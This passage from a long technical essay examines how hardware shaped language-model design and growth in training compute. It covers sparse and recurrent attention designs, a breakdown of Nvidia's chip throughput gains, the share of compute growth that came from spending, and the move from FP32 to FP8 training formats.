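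To make this work, Dao and Gu simplified the recurrence further, so that a single number controls how fast a whole head discards earlier information. Here the chip clearly influenced the mathematics of the network. In return for this simplification, the speed of the matrix units made much larger states practical. The first Mamba normally used a state of 16 numbers per channel, and Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 128.

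*Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes a large gain in speed to its mix of Mamba and attention layers, because Mamba layers don't need a growing cache. Nvidia measured up to 5.9 times the throughput of rival open models at similar accuracy. But it ran its own model on its own software and the rivals on different software, so the design may not account for the whole gap.

### Reading only some of the tokens

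Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, explains why many earlier versions saved operations but little time. Some speed up only prompt processing or only generation. Others select tokens separately for each head, which works badly with grouped-query attention. If 16 heads share one set of keys and each uses a different 1,000 tokens, the chip may have to load keys for 16,000 tokens.

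Yuan and colleagues' own design selects whole blocks of 64 neighbouring tokens, and all heads in a group use the same blocks, so the chip can read memory in long continuous stretches and use its tensor cores. For each new token, the model reads 16 selected blocks, the latest 512 tokens, and short summaries of everything else. With 65,536 tokens of text, it loads the equivalent of 5,632 tokens, or 11.6 times fewer. Yuan and colleagues expect generation to speed up by the same factor, because memory traffic limits its speed. In training on A100s, they measured speed-ups of 9 times for the forward pass and 6 times for the backward pass.

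Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model scored slightly higher on average on general tests (0.456 against 0.443) and on long texts (0.469 against 0.437). They also found that high attention scores tend to occur in clusters, so handling text in blocks fits the pattern of attention as well as the design of the chip.

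Selecting tokens in blocks may not be essential, however. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) tested selecting individual tokens on an H100 and included the time spent choosing them. With separate keys and values for every head, the method was as fast as reading every token when it read half of them, and only 4.17 times faster when it read one in a hundred. DeepSeek switched to individual tokens in V3.2, where all heads share each token's compressed vector, so each token the chip fetches serves every head.

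DeepSeek's later models combine selection with compression. With a million tokens of context, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations per token and 10 per cent of its cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that storing and moving the cache have become the more pressing problem because sparse attention has reduced the arithmetic. That model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. At the first model's rate, a million tokens would have filled about 390 billion bytes, or the memory of nearly five H100s.

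### What the open models of 2026 use

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counts 138 open models, some from before 2026, by design. A model can fall into several categories.

| Design | Models out of 138 |
|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | 96 |
| Some layers that see only recent tokens | 46 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 36 |
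| DeltaNet and similar linear recurrent layers | 23 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 14 |
| Mamba and similar recurrent layers | 9 |
| Original multi-head attention | 4 |
| No attention at all | 1 |

FlashAttention is missing because it changes how attention is computed without changing the network. The block-based design of Yuan and colleagues is also missing, although other companies have adopted DeepSeek's token-by-token successor to it.

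Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, also gives details of individual models. These are some of the large ones released between September and November 2026:

| Model | Layers that mix information between tokens | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 38 with compressed sparse attention, 2 that see only recent tokens | 2.9% in generation |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 62 grouped-query, of which 46 see only recent tokens | 5.1% |
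| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 40 Mamba-2, 8 grouped-query | 10% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 72 latent, with DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 69 linear recurrent, 24 latent with DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 3.7% |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 78 latent, with DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 6.4% |

All six models use mixtures of experts and none keeps the original form of attention, but they otherwise differ a good deal. Meta's has no recurrent layers, while recurrent layers outnumber attention layers by five to one in Nvidia's and by almost three to one in Moonshot's. Similar memory constraints have evidently not led every company to the same design.

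Nvidia's choice seems to increase speed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model of almost the same size, on a test that imitates an AI agent's work. Qwen3.5 also mixes recurrent and attention layers, so recurrence alone can't explain the difference.

### Whether transformers learn more per operation

The main alternative to the hardware explanation is that transformers won because they learn more from each operation. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, while a transformer can go back to any earlier token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, a gap that faster chips would not have closed.

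Danieli and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing the LSTM's disadvantage on parallel hardware. Their method guesses all the hidden states in a sequence, measures how far each one is from what the recurrence requires, and corrects them all together. The correction is linear, so the chip can merge its steps in pairs, as it does for Mamba. Three rounds were enough, so a 1,024-token sequence takes about 30 parallel steps instead of 1,024 serial ones. The method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states one by one.

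They used it to train an LSTM and a simpler relative, a GRU, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model of similar size on the same dataset. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The LSTM did slightly better than the transformer once it could train in parallel, but it was not the same LSTM that lost in 2017, so the result supports the hardware explanation less than it first appears to. In the original LSTM, every number in the hidden state can affect every other at each step. Merging two such steps means multiplying two full matrices, which takes about a billion MACs for a width of 1,024. Danieli and colleagues therefore let each number depend only on its own past and used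 other layers to mix the numbers. They also replaced the attention in a modern transformer with the new cells, and added a short convolution and a gate from Mamba that the transformer they compared it with did not have. The results on other tests were mixed. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the transformer scored 61 per cent and the LSTM 58.

The experiment shows that recurrence can work well at this scale if it suits the chip, but not that the older LSTMs would have matched transformers on better hardware.

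Neither suitability for the chip nor learning per operation fully explains the models of 2026. Of Raschka's 138 models, 137 keep at least some attention, although its growing cache makes it a poor fit for the chip during generation and linear recurrent layers avoid that problem. If suitability for the chip were all that mattered, designers should have dropped attention by now. Developers have instead worked hard to make it more efficient, presumably because it does something that a fixed-size state cannot. But if learning per operation were all that mattered, nobody would have needed to make recurrence linear or to choose tokens in blocks. The hardware seems to explain why researchers abandoned the LSTM when they did and much of the form that later designs took, but it explains much less convincingly why attention has lasted.

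A cleaner test would train an original LSTM and a transformer on the same data and compare them twice, once at equal numbers of operations and once at equal chip time. If the LSTM kept up at equal operations and fell behind only at equal time, hardware would be the better explanation. If it fell behind at equal operations too, the transformer's advantage would lie at least partly in how it learns. The test would need actual operation counts rather than estimates like those in the 2017 paper, which were chip time multiplied by an assumed speed. Both networks would also need equally good tuning and the same modern additions.

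The comparison would also need several model sizes and text lengths. Kaplan and colleagues' result suggests that an LSTM might pass the test on short passages and fail it on long ones. A small run could also miss an advantage that appears only with more compute. However, the unmodified LSTM is so slow on current chips that few people would pay to train a large one.

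## Where the gain per chip came from, and how much compute was simply bought

Nvidia's K20X chip, released in 2012, could do 3.94 trillion operations per second. Its H100, released ten years later, can do about 4,000 trillion. People call this thousandfold gain "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. IEEE Spectrum coined the name, according to Merritt's article *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, defines the law as a doubling of GPU inference performance every year. Moore's law would have given a factor of only 32 over the same decade.

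The thousandfold gain is weaker evidence that hardware drove the progress than it appears. The two figures being compared count different kinds of operation, and training compute also grew because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer.

### Four factors that multiply to a thousand

Dally divides the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000.

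The actual ratio is 4,000 ÷ 3.94 ≈ 1,015, so the product is right.

The factor of 16 for number formats reflects the change from FP32 on the K20X to FP8 on the H100. It probably comes from the square rule, by which a multiplier for numbers with a quarter of the bits needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry, though Dally's slides don't include a derivation.

Complex instructions save energy because each one does many MACs for a single overhead of 30 pJ. An FP16 multiply-add uses 1.5 pJ for the arithmetic, so the overhead is 95 per cent of the total. An instruction that adds up four products uses 6 pJ for the arithmetic, and the overhead is still 83 per cent. The tensor core's FP16 matrix instruction uses 110 pJ, which cuts the overhead's share to 21 per cent. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first tensor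 cores did 64 MACs at a time. If the 110 pJ covers those 64, the energy per MAC falls from 31.5 pJ to 2.2 pJ, a factor of about 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

Merritt stresses that the move from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre one contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain. These process names once described the size of a transistor. For decades, smaller transistors were the main source of faster chips, but the heat they produce now limits how hard a chip can run them.

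The last factor of two comes from Nvidia's two-in-four sparsity pattern. The H100's advertised speed of 4,000 trillion FP8 operations per second includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A program whose weights don't fit the pattern gets half that speed, or about 2,000 trillion operations per second.

### Another way to divide the same gain

Dally's factors do not show how much faster the chip became with each change. On the H100, going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers raises throughput only four times, not 16, because each halving of the length doubles it. The tensor cores add a factor of 7.4, by the Stanford figures. These figures give a different division of almost the same total:

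| Source of the gain, K20X to H100 | Dally's factor | Factor in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process (Dally), or all growth in ordinary FP32 throughput | 2.5 | 17 |
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4 |
| Complex instructions, or tensor cores | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Ordinary FP32 throughput rose 17-fold without help from shorter numbers or matrix instructions. On Dally's figures, a better manufacturing process can account for only a factor of 2.5. Higher power probably accounts for some of the rest, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power rating of Nvidia's fastest chips rose by 8.6 per cent a year, or about 2.3-fold in a decade.

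Dally's division seems to measure how much circuitry or energy each change saved, while the other measures how much speed each added. Both are valid, but quoting the 16 as the speed-up from shorter numbers overstates that speed-up by a factor of about four. In the throughput figures, tensor cores, a change in chip design, also matter more than the change in number format.

### Five thousand times in twelve years

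Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second. That is 5,076 times the K20X. His factors are now

32 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 3 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (die size) = 4,800.

The B200 joins two dies (single pieces of silicon), each as large as the manufacturing equipment can make. The B200's figure is also for FP4, which uses half as many bits as the H100's FP8. The gain in energy efficiency on the slide is 1,250 times, which implies that the B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X.

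The chart rises fivefold from the H100 to the B200. The shorter number format accounts for a factor of two and the second die for another two, which leaves a factor of about 1.25 for everything else. Putting two dies in one package takes impressive engineering, but the computing power it adds is more like the gain from buying a second chip than from designing a better one.

### The same chips at a fixed format

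A fairer comparison keeps the number format the same. The table compares Dally's figures with those in Epoch AI's hardware database, which come mostly from the manufacturers' datasheets. All figures are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Dally's chart | Type of operation in the chart | FP32, ordinary units | Dense FP16 or BF16, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | 3.9 | |
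| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 11 | |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16, tensor cores | 16 | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, sparse | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 67 | 990 |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 62 | 2,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | | | 80 | 2,500 |

Ordinary FP32 throughput rose 17-fold from the K20X to the H100, less than Moore's law would predict, and is slightly lower on the B200. Nvidia had little reason to improve it, because by then almost everyone trained networks on the tensor cores.

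Dense 16-bit arithmetic is closer to what developers use for training than the arithmetic behind the figures on Dally's chart. Dense 16-bit throughput rose 18-fold in the seven years from the V100 to the B200, while the chart's figures rose 160-fold. Most of the difference comes from the move from FP16 to FP4, which contributes a factor of four, and from sparsity, which contributes a factor of two. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100, but it has two dies, so it is only 1.1 times as fast per die.

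However, a comparison that starts in 2017 with the V100 leaves out the jump from the P100 to the V100. The V100 was the first chip with tensor cores, and its FP16 throughput was almost six times the P100's. This jump is probably the best single piece of evidence on the chart for better hardware design.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT estimated from 102 Nvidia datacentre chips released between 2007 and 2025 that dense FP16 throughput grew by 62 per cent a year and FP32 by 51 per cent. Over ten years, these rates give gains of about 127-fold and 63-fold. They object to Huang's law because it mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

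Even these series mix formats. Nvidia's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 figures for those years in the FP16 series. From 2020, they count TF32 on tensor cores as FP32, though TF32 rounds as coarsely as FP16. Epoch AI reports much slower growth for 16-bit arithmetic, at 36 per cent a year, partly because it treats tensor cores as an additional improvement and includes chips from other makers.

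Short formats bring a real gain when a network's answers stay equally good, because an FP8 operation is then worth as much to the network's owner as an FP32 one. But part of the credit for that gain belongs to the researchers who found ways for networks to tolerate fewer bits. Dally's chart also describes inference, so its FP4 figure is weak evidence of how fast a developer could train a model.

Nvidia also made room for some of this arithmetic by cutting back on other kinds. Throughput in FP64, which matters for scientific simulation, has fallen in its best chips since 2022. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times faster than Nvidia's best in FP64, but only 1.12 times faster in FP16.

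### Peak speed and training speed

All these figures are theoretical peaks. Memory bandwidth grew by about 23 per cent a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, much more slowly than arithmetic. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so a program must perform about 275 FLOP per byte to reach the chip's full BF16 speed, compared with 156 on the A100. Programs that perform fewer FLOP per byte gain less from a new chip than the table suggests.

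Software can also make an old chip faster. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard networks, Dally reports that the H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than the A100 had been two and a half years earlier. Over the same period, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. Comparing the H100's result with the A100's first one therefore attributes some of the gain from software to the chip.

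### More chips and longer training

Epoch AI estimated how fast throughput per chip, the number of chips and training time each grew in the largest training runs from 2018 onward:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

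Because the factors multiply, the shares are calculated from logarithms, so two doublings count twice as much as one. Together, the three rates give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the measured 4.2, because many developers did not disclose every figure. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it could estimate it for only 22 models. Utilisation seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year and would account for roughly 7 per cent of the growth.

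By this estimate, faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that throughput per chip grew by a factor of 1.4 a year when measured from 2018, and 1.6 when measured from 2017. A likely reason for the difference is that tensor cores arrived in 2017.

Over a longer period, gains per chip account for a larger share of the growth in training compute. Dally estimates that training compute grew 10 million times in 12 years. From the K20X in FP32 to the B200 in dense BF16, throughput per chip grew about 560 times. More chips, longer training and better utilisation account for the remaining factor of about 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, the gain per chip made up 39 per cent of the growth. Dally's own figure of a 5,000-fold gain per chip would raise that share to 53 per cent, but only if developers trained in FP4 with half the weights set to zero.

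The relative contributions of better chips and more chips depend heavily on which runs are compared. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for a Neural Architecture Search run in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The number of chips grew 20-fold, while throughput per chip grew about 230-fold if the older run used FP32 and the newer one dense BF16. Better chips contributed far more than extra chips in this pair, but mainly because the 2016 run used an exceptional number of chips for its time.

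Better chip data also raises Hernandez and Brown's estimate of how much hardware contributed to the growth in training compute up to 2018. They used Moore's law to estimate that hardware supplied only three of the 18 doublings. In Epoch AI's database, the V100's FP16 throughput on tensor cores is 75 times the FP32 throughput of the GTX 580, the GPU model used to train AlexNet. For a developer who could use the tensor cores fully, hardware therefore supplied six doublings, a third of the total.

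### What a dollar buys

Throughput per chip overstates the progress in hardware because the chips also became more expensive. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest chip rose by 23 per cent a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, two old chips would provide the same computing power for the same price, though they would use more electricity and have to be connected.

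Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Over nine years, that is nearly the same annual rate.

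Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

The price of a chip includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of making it. Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers, so their performance per dollar is not directly comparable. At the end of 2025, the TPU gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 gave 2.3 times. If Nvidia cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in the technology.

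At Epoch AI's rate, performance per dollar would grow 54-fold in a decade. It would grow 31-fold at the 41 per cent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for dense FP16, and 14-fold using Barnett's figure. All three are well below the 180-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress would give over ten years. Fully counting the benefit of shorter formats would narrow the gap.

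### How much of the growth was spending

Training compute grows when developers spend more or when each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the annual growth in training compute for leading language models at 5 times and in training costs at 3.5 times. Training compute per dollar therefore grew by about 1.4 times a year, and on a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth in compute.

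The same calculation works for the leading AI supercomputers and for all the AI chips sold in a quarter:

| | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of leading language models | 5 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 78% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | Doubles every 9 months | Doubles every 13 months | 69% |
| AI chips sold, first quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 40 times | 16 times | 75% |
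| AI chips sold, first quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 6.6 times | 2.7 times | 52% |

These shares are approximate because the rates for training compute and training costs may cover slightly different years, and the chip figures ignore gains from shorter formats. The last two rows use the same data but differ a good deal. During 2023, after ChatGPT's success, buyers increased their spending about sixfold while performance per dollar hardly changed. From 2024, when the Blackwell chips arrived, better performance per dollar contributed almost as much as higher spending.

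The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, according to Epoch AI. That estimate does not yet include Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful, and most of the increase came from shipping more chips.

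Individual developers' budgets have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times as high.

Operations per second can also understate how much the hardware improved. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The index also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which limit how fast a model can generate text.

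Gains from compute therefore don't always come from better hardware. If a developer trains a better model by renting ten times as many H100s, the improvement comes from compute but doesn't require a faster chip. Much of the evidence that people cite for hardware, including the trend in "AI and Compute", is of this kind.

Spending and hardware are not fully independent, though. Thousands of chips can work on one model only if engineers have built fast connections between them, and companies might never have spent so much if arithmetic had stayed expensive. Those who credit algorithms can argue that companies spent the money because better algorithms had made the models useful. Dividing the growth into shares cannot settle which explanation is right, because one factor may have caused another.

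Developers still needed better chips, even though these account for only a modest share of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would require 40,000 H100s running for a year in BF16, or ten million K20Xs running for a year in FP32. Nvidia sold only about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the H100's best quarter. At that rate, supplying enough K20Xs for this one model would have taken more than three years.

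## How training moved from thirty-two bits to eight

Faster arithmetic on short numbers helps training only if networks can still learn with it. In 2017, FP32 was still the normal format for training, although Nvidia already sold chips with faster FP16 arithmetic. Switching a training program to FP16 without other changes often fails, because small numbers that the network needs for learning round to zero.

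### What rounding wipes out

The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which the program uses to correct that weight. Many gradients are tiny. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000002 rounds to zero and its weight gets no correction, a problem called gradient underflow.

A correction can also vanish when the program adds it to the weight, even if FP16 can store the correction itself. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.00098 apart, so adding 0.0004 to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1. After a thousand such corrections, the weight is still 1 instead of 1.4.

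Long sums lose accuracy for a similar reason. Suppose a neuron adds 4,096 products of 0.1 each. The correct total is 409.6, but an FP16 running sum stops increasing at 256. The next FP16 value above 256 is 256.25, so 256.1 rounds back to 256.

### Rounding at random

Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, tackled the vanishing corrections by changing how numbers round. Ordinary rounding always picks the nearest value. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random and favours the closer one. If ⌊x⌋ is the neighbour below x, and ε is the gap between the neighbours, then

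x rounds up to ⌊x⌋ + ε with probability (x − ⌊x⌋)/ε, and otherwise down to ⌊x⌋.

The average result is exactly x. In the example above, 1.0004 lies 41 per cent of the way from 1 to the next FP16 value, so it rounds up 41 per cent of the time. After a thousand corrections, the weight has risen by about 410 steps of 0.00098, to about 1.4. Because the rounding is random, a single weight typically misses that value by about 0.015, but networks tolerate this kind of noise fairly well.

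Gupta and colleagues at IBM tested the idea with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The table shows the test errors.

| Dataset | FP32 | 16 bits, nearest | 16 bits, stochastic (14 after the binary point) | 16 bits, stochastic (12 after the binary point) |
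|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77% | Failed to converge | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | Collapsed after a few passes | 25.4% | 28.8% |

Switching the CIFAR-10 network to 20-bit numbers and training it for another 15 to 20 passes reversed most of the damage shown in the last column, bringing its error almost down to the FP32 level. A plain network on MNIST needed less precision. With 14 bits after the binary point, it learned equally well under either rounding rule, and with stochastic rounding it needed only 8.

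Gupta and colleagues also built a matrix multiplier on a reprogrammable chip. The circuits for stochastic rounding used less than 4 per cent of the chip's resources, and the chip did 37 billion operations per joule, compared with 1 to 5 billion for the processors and graphics cards of the time. They argued that designers should start from the errors a network can tolerate and simplify the hardware to match. They also noted that Höhfeld and Fahlman had applied stochastic rounding to weight corrections in 1992.

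### Mixed-precision training

The method that spread kept ordinary rounding and used more bits in the places where FP16 fails. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, a joint paper from Baidu and Nvidia, keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Round the master weights to a temporary FP16 copy.
2. Run the forward pass on FP16 numbers, adding up the products in FP32, and compute the loss, the number that measures the network's error.
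3. Multiply the loss by a constant S.
4. Run the backward pass in FP16. Each gradient is proportional to the loss, so it comes out S times larger.
5. Convert the gradients to FP32 and divide them by S.
6. Correct the master weights in FP32, or skip the correction if any gradient has overflowed.

Steps 3 to 5 are loss scaling, which deals with gradient underflow. With S = 1,024, the gradient of 0.00000002 becomes about 0.00002, which FP16 can store with an error of roughly 0.1 per cent. The master copy preserves the small corrections because neighbouring FP32 values just above 1 are only 0.0000001 apart. The FP32 running sum limits rounding error in the long additions.

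The next table gives some of the results. The first two networks classify photographs and the other two locate objects in them. Higher scores are better.

| Network | FP32 | Mixed precision without loss scaling | Mixed precision with loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.77% | 56.93% | Not needed |
| ResNet-50 | 75.92% | 76.04% | Not needed |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Multibox SSD | 76.9% | Diverged | 77.1% |

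A loss-scaling factor of 8 was enough for Multibox SSD, so the gradients that mattered lay just below the smallest values FP16 can represent. A large language model built from LSTM layers needed a factor of 128. Without loss scaling, it trained normally for 300,000 steps before it began to fail, so a short trial would have missed the problem. The master copy of the weights mattered at least as much. A Mandarin speech recogniser that matched FP32 accuracy with the master copy was 80 per cent less accurate, in relative terms, without it.

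Mixed precision lowered error rates by about 5 to 10 per cent in the main speech tests run by Narang and colleagues. They suggest that lower precision may make a network less likely to memorise its training examples. Chance is just as likely an explanation, since their FP32 translation runs varied noticeably even with identical settings.

The master copy makes the weights take up 50 per cent more memory than in FP32 training. But most training memory holds activations, which shrink by half, so total use also falls by roughly half. On Nvidia's V100, operations limited by arithmetic or memory ran two to six times faster than in FP32. The paper left the speed of complete training runs to later work.

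If S is too small, gradients still underflow, and if it is too large, they exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer underflows without scaling, and more than a third still do with S = 65,536. Programs now adjust S during training, raising it after a run of steps without overflow and cutting it as soon as an overflow occurs. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), enabling this adjustment usually takes a single setting or a few lines of code.

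### Range instead of precision

BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary because it has about the same range as FP32, so a gradient of 0.00000002 is far above the smallest value it can represent. But neighbouring BF16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Kalamkar and colleagues therefore kept the master weights and running sums in FP32 when they tested the format in 2019.

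They imitated BF16 on FP32 hardware by rounding off the last 16 bits, so the tests measured accuracy but not speed. AlexNet reached 57.2 per cent accuracy in BF16 and 57.4 in FP32, while ResNet-50 reached 75.7 per cent in both. A German-to-English translation system also got the same score in both. None of the networks needed new settings, whereas FP16 needed a suitable S, which could take a lot of trial and error to find, especially for recurrent networks.

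Training may not even need the master copy. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) reports that training entirely on 16-bit arithmetic units can match FP32 if the chip supports stochastic rounding and Kahan summation. Kahan summation saves the rounding error from each addition and feeds it into the next.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) finds that FP16 and BF16 each took roughly three years to spread to about half of new models and became the default within five. The figures cover the 272 of 837 models whose training format Epoch AI could identify. Many of the best-known recent models are missing because their developers no longer publish such details.

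### From sixteen bits to eight

FP8 has so few bits that it is hard for one format to provide both enough range and enough precision. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) used a single format with five exponent bits and kept the running sums in 16 bits. In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues recommended two formats. E4M3, which is more precise, holds weights and activations, while E5M2 holds gradients, whose sizes vary more.

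Loss scaling is inadequate for FP8 because a single S scales every gradient by the same amount, while different layers need different amounts. Skipping a step after each overflow would also waste too many steps. Instead, each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) gets its own scale factor. The program multiplies the tensor by this factor so that its largest value lands near the format's maximum (448 for E4M3), clips any values that still overflow, and divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication.

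With this scheme, a GPT-style model with 22 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 7.24, compared with 7.21 in 16 bits. Three-quarters of the way through training, a model with 175 billion parameters had reached 6.68, compared with 6.65 in 16 bits. Of 13 image networks, only MobileNet v2 fell short by more than the usual variation between runs. But these experiments also simulated FP8, by rounding each input to an FP8 value and then doing the arithmetic in a longer format, so they would not have revealed any weakness in a real chip's FP8 arithmetic.

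### DeepSeek-V3's scheme

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and found that its tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 per cent. To limit the error, DeepSeek's engineers moved each partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and added it to an FP32 total there.

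DeepSeek also replaced the single scale factor per tensor, which works badly when a tensor contains outliers. If one activation is 1,000 and many others are about 0.001, scaling 1,000 down to E4M3's maximum of 448 also shrinks 0.001 to about 0.00045, which E4M3 rounds to zero. DeepSeek instead gave a separate factor to each tile of 128 activations belonging to one token, and to each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an outlier affects the rounding only of values in its own tile or block. In a tile whose largest value is 1, the factor is 448, so 0.001 becomes 0.448, which E4M3 stores as 0.4375, an error of about 2 per cent.

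The small tiles supply much of the range that E5M2's extra exponent bit had provided, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 everywhere, including for gradients. The tiles also added little time, because the partial sums were already going to the ordinary arithmetic units every 128 products, and those units could apply the scale factors at that point.

The shape of the tiles affected training stability. When DeepSeek also used 128 × 128 blocks for the activation gradients, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. In its report, DeepSeek hypothesizes that these gradients differ greatly from token to token, so one scaling factor for 128 tokens fits most of them badly.

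Several parts of the model never moved to FP8:

| Part of the training | Format |
|---|---|
| The three large matrix products of each linear layer (one forward, two backward) | FP8 inputs |
| Embedding table, output layer, expert router, normalisation and attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Running averages of past gradients, which steer the corrections | BF16 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |

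To check the result, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 loss, a difference that DeepSeek attributes to the normal randomness of training. Even if the difference were a real drop in quality, about 5 per cent more compute would make up for it, based on Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute.

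The gain in speed is less certain. FP8 doubles peak throughput, but the web notes *low precision training* estimate that a good recipe on Blackwell makes training only 50 to 60 per cent faster than in BF16. *FP8-RL* (2026) found no significant speed-up in training when it applied FP8 to reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. FP8 helped there mainly because the model then used the same number format for training and for generating answers.

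### What large runs use in 2026

No single format has taken over. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, treats BF16 as standard practice but calls FP8 essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. Part of the reason is speed, but FP8 also saves memory, including about 16 gigabytes of activation memory per GPU for DeepSeek-V3.

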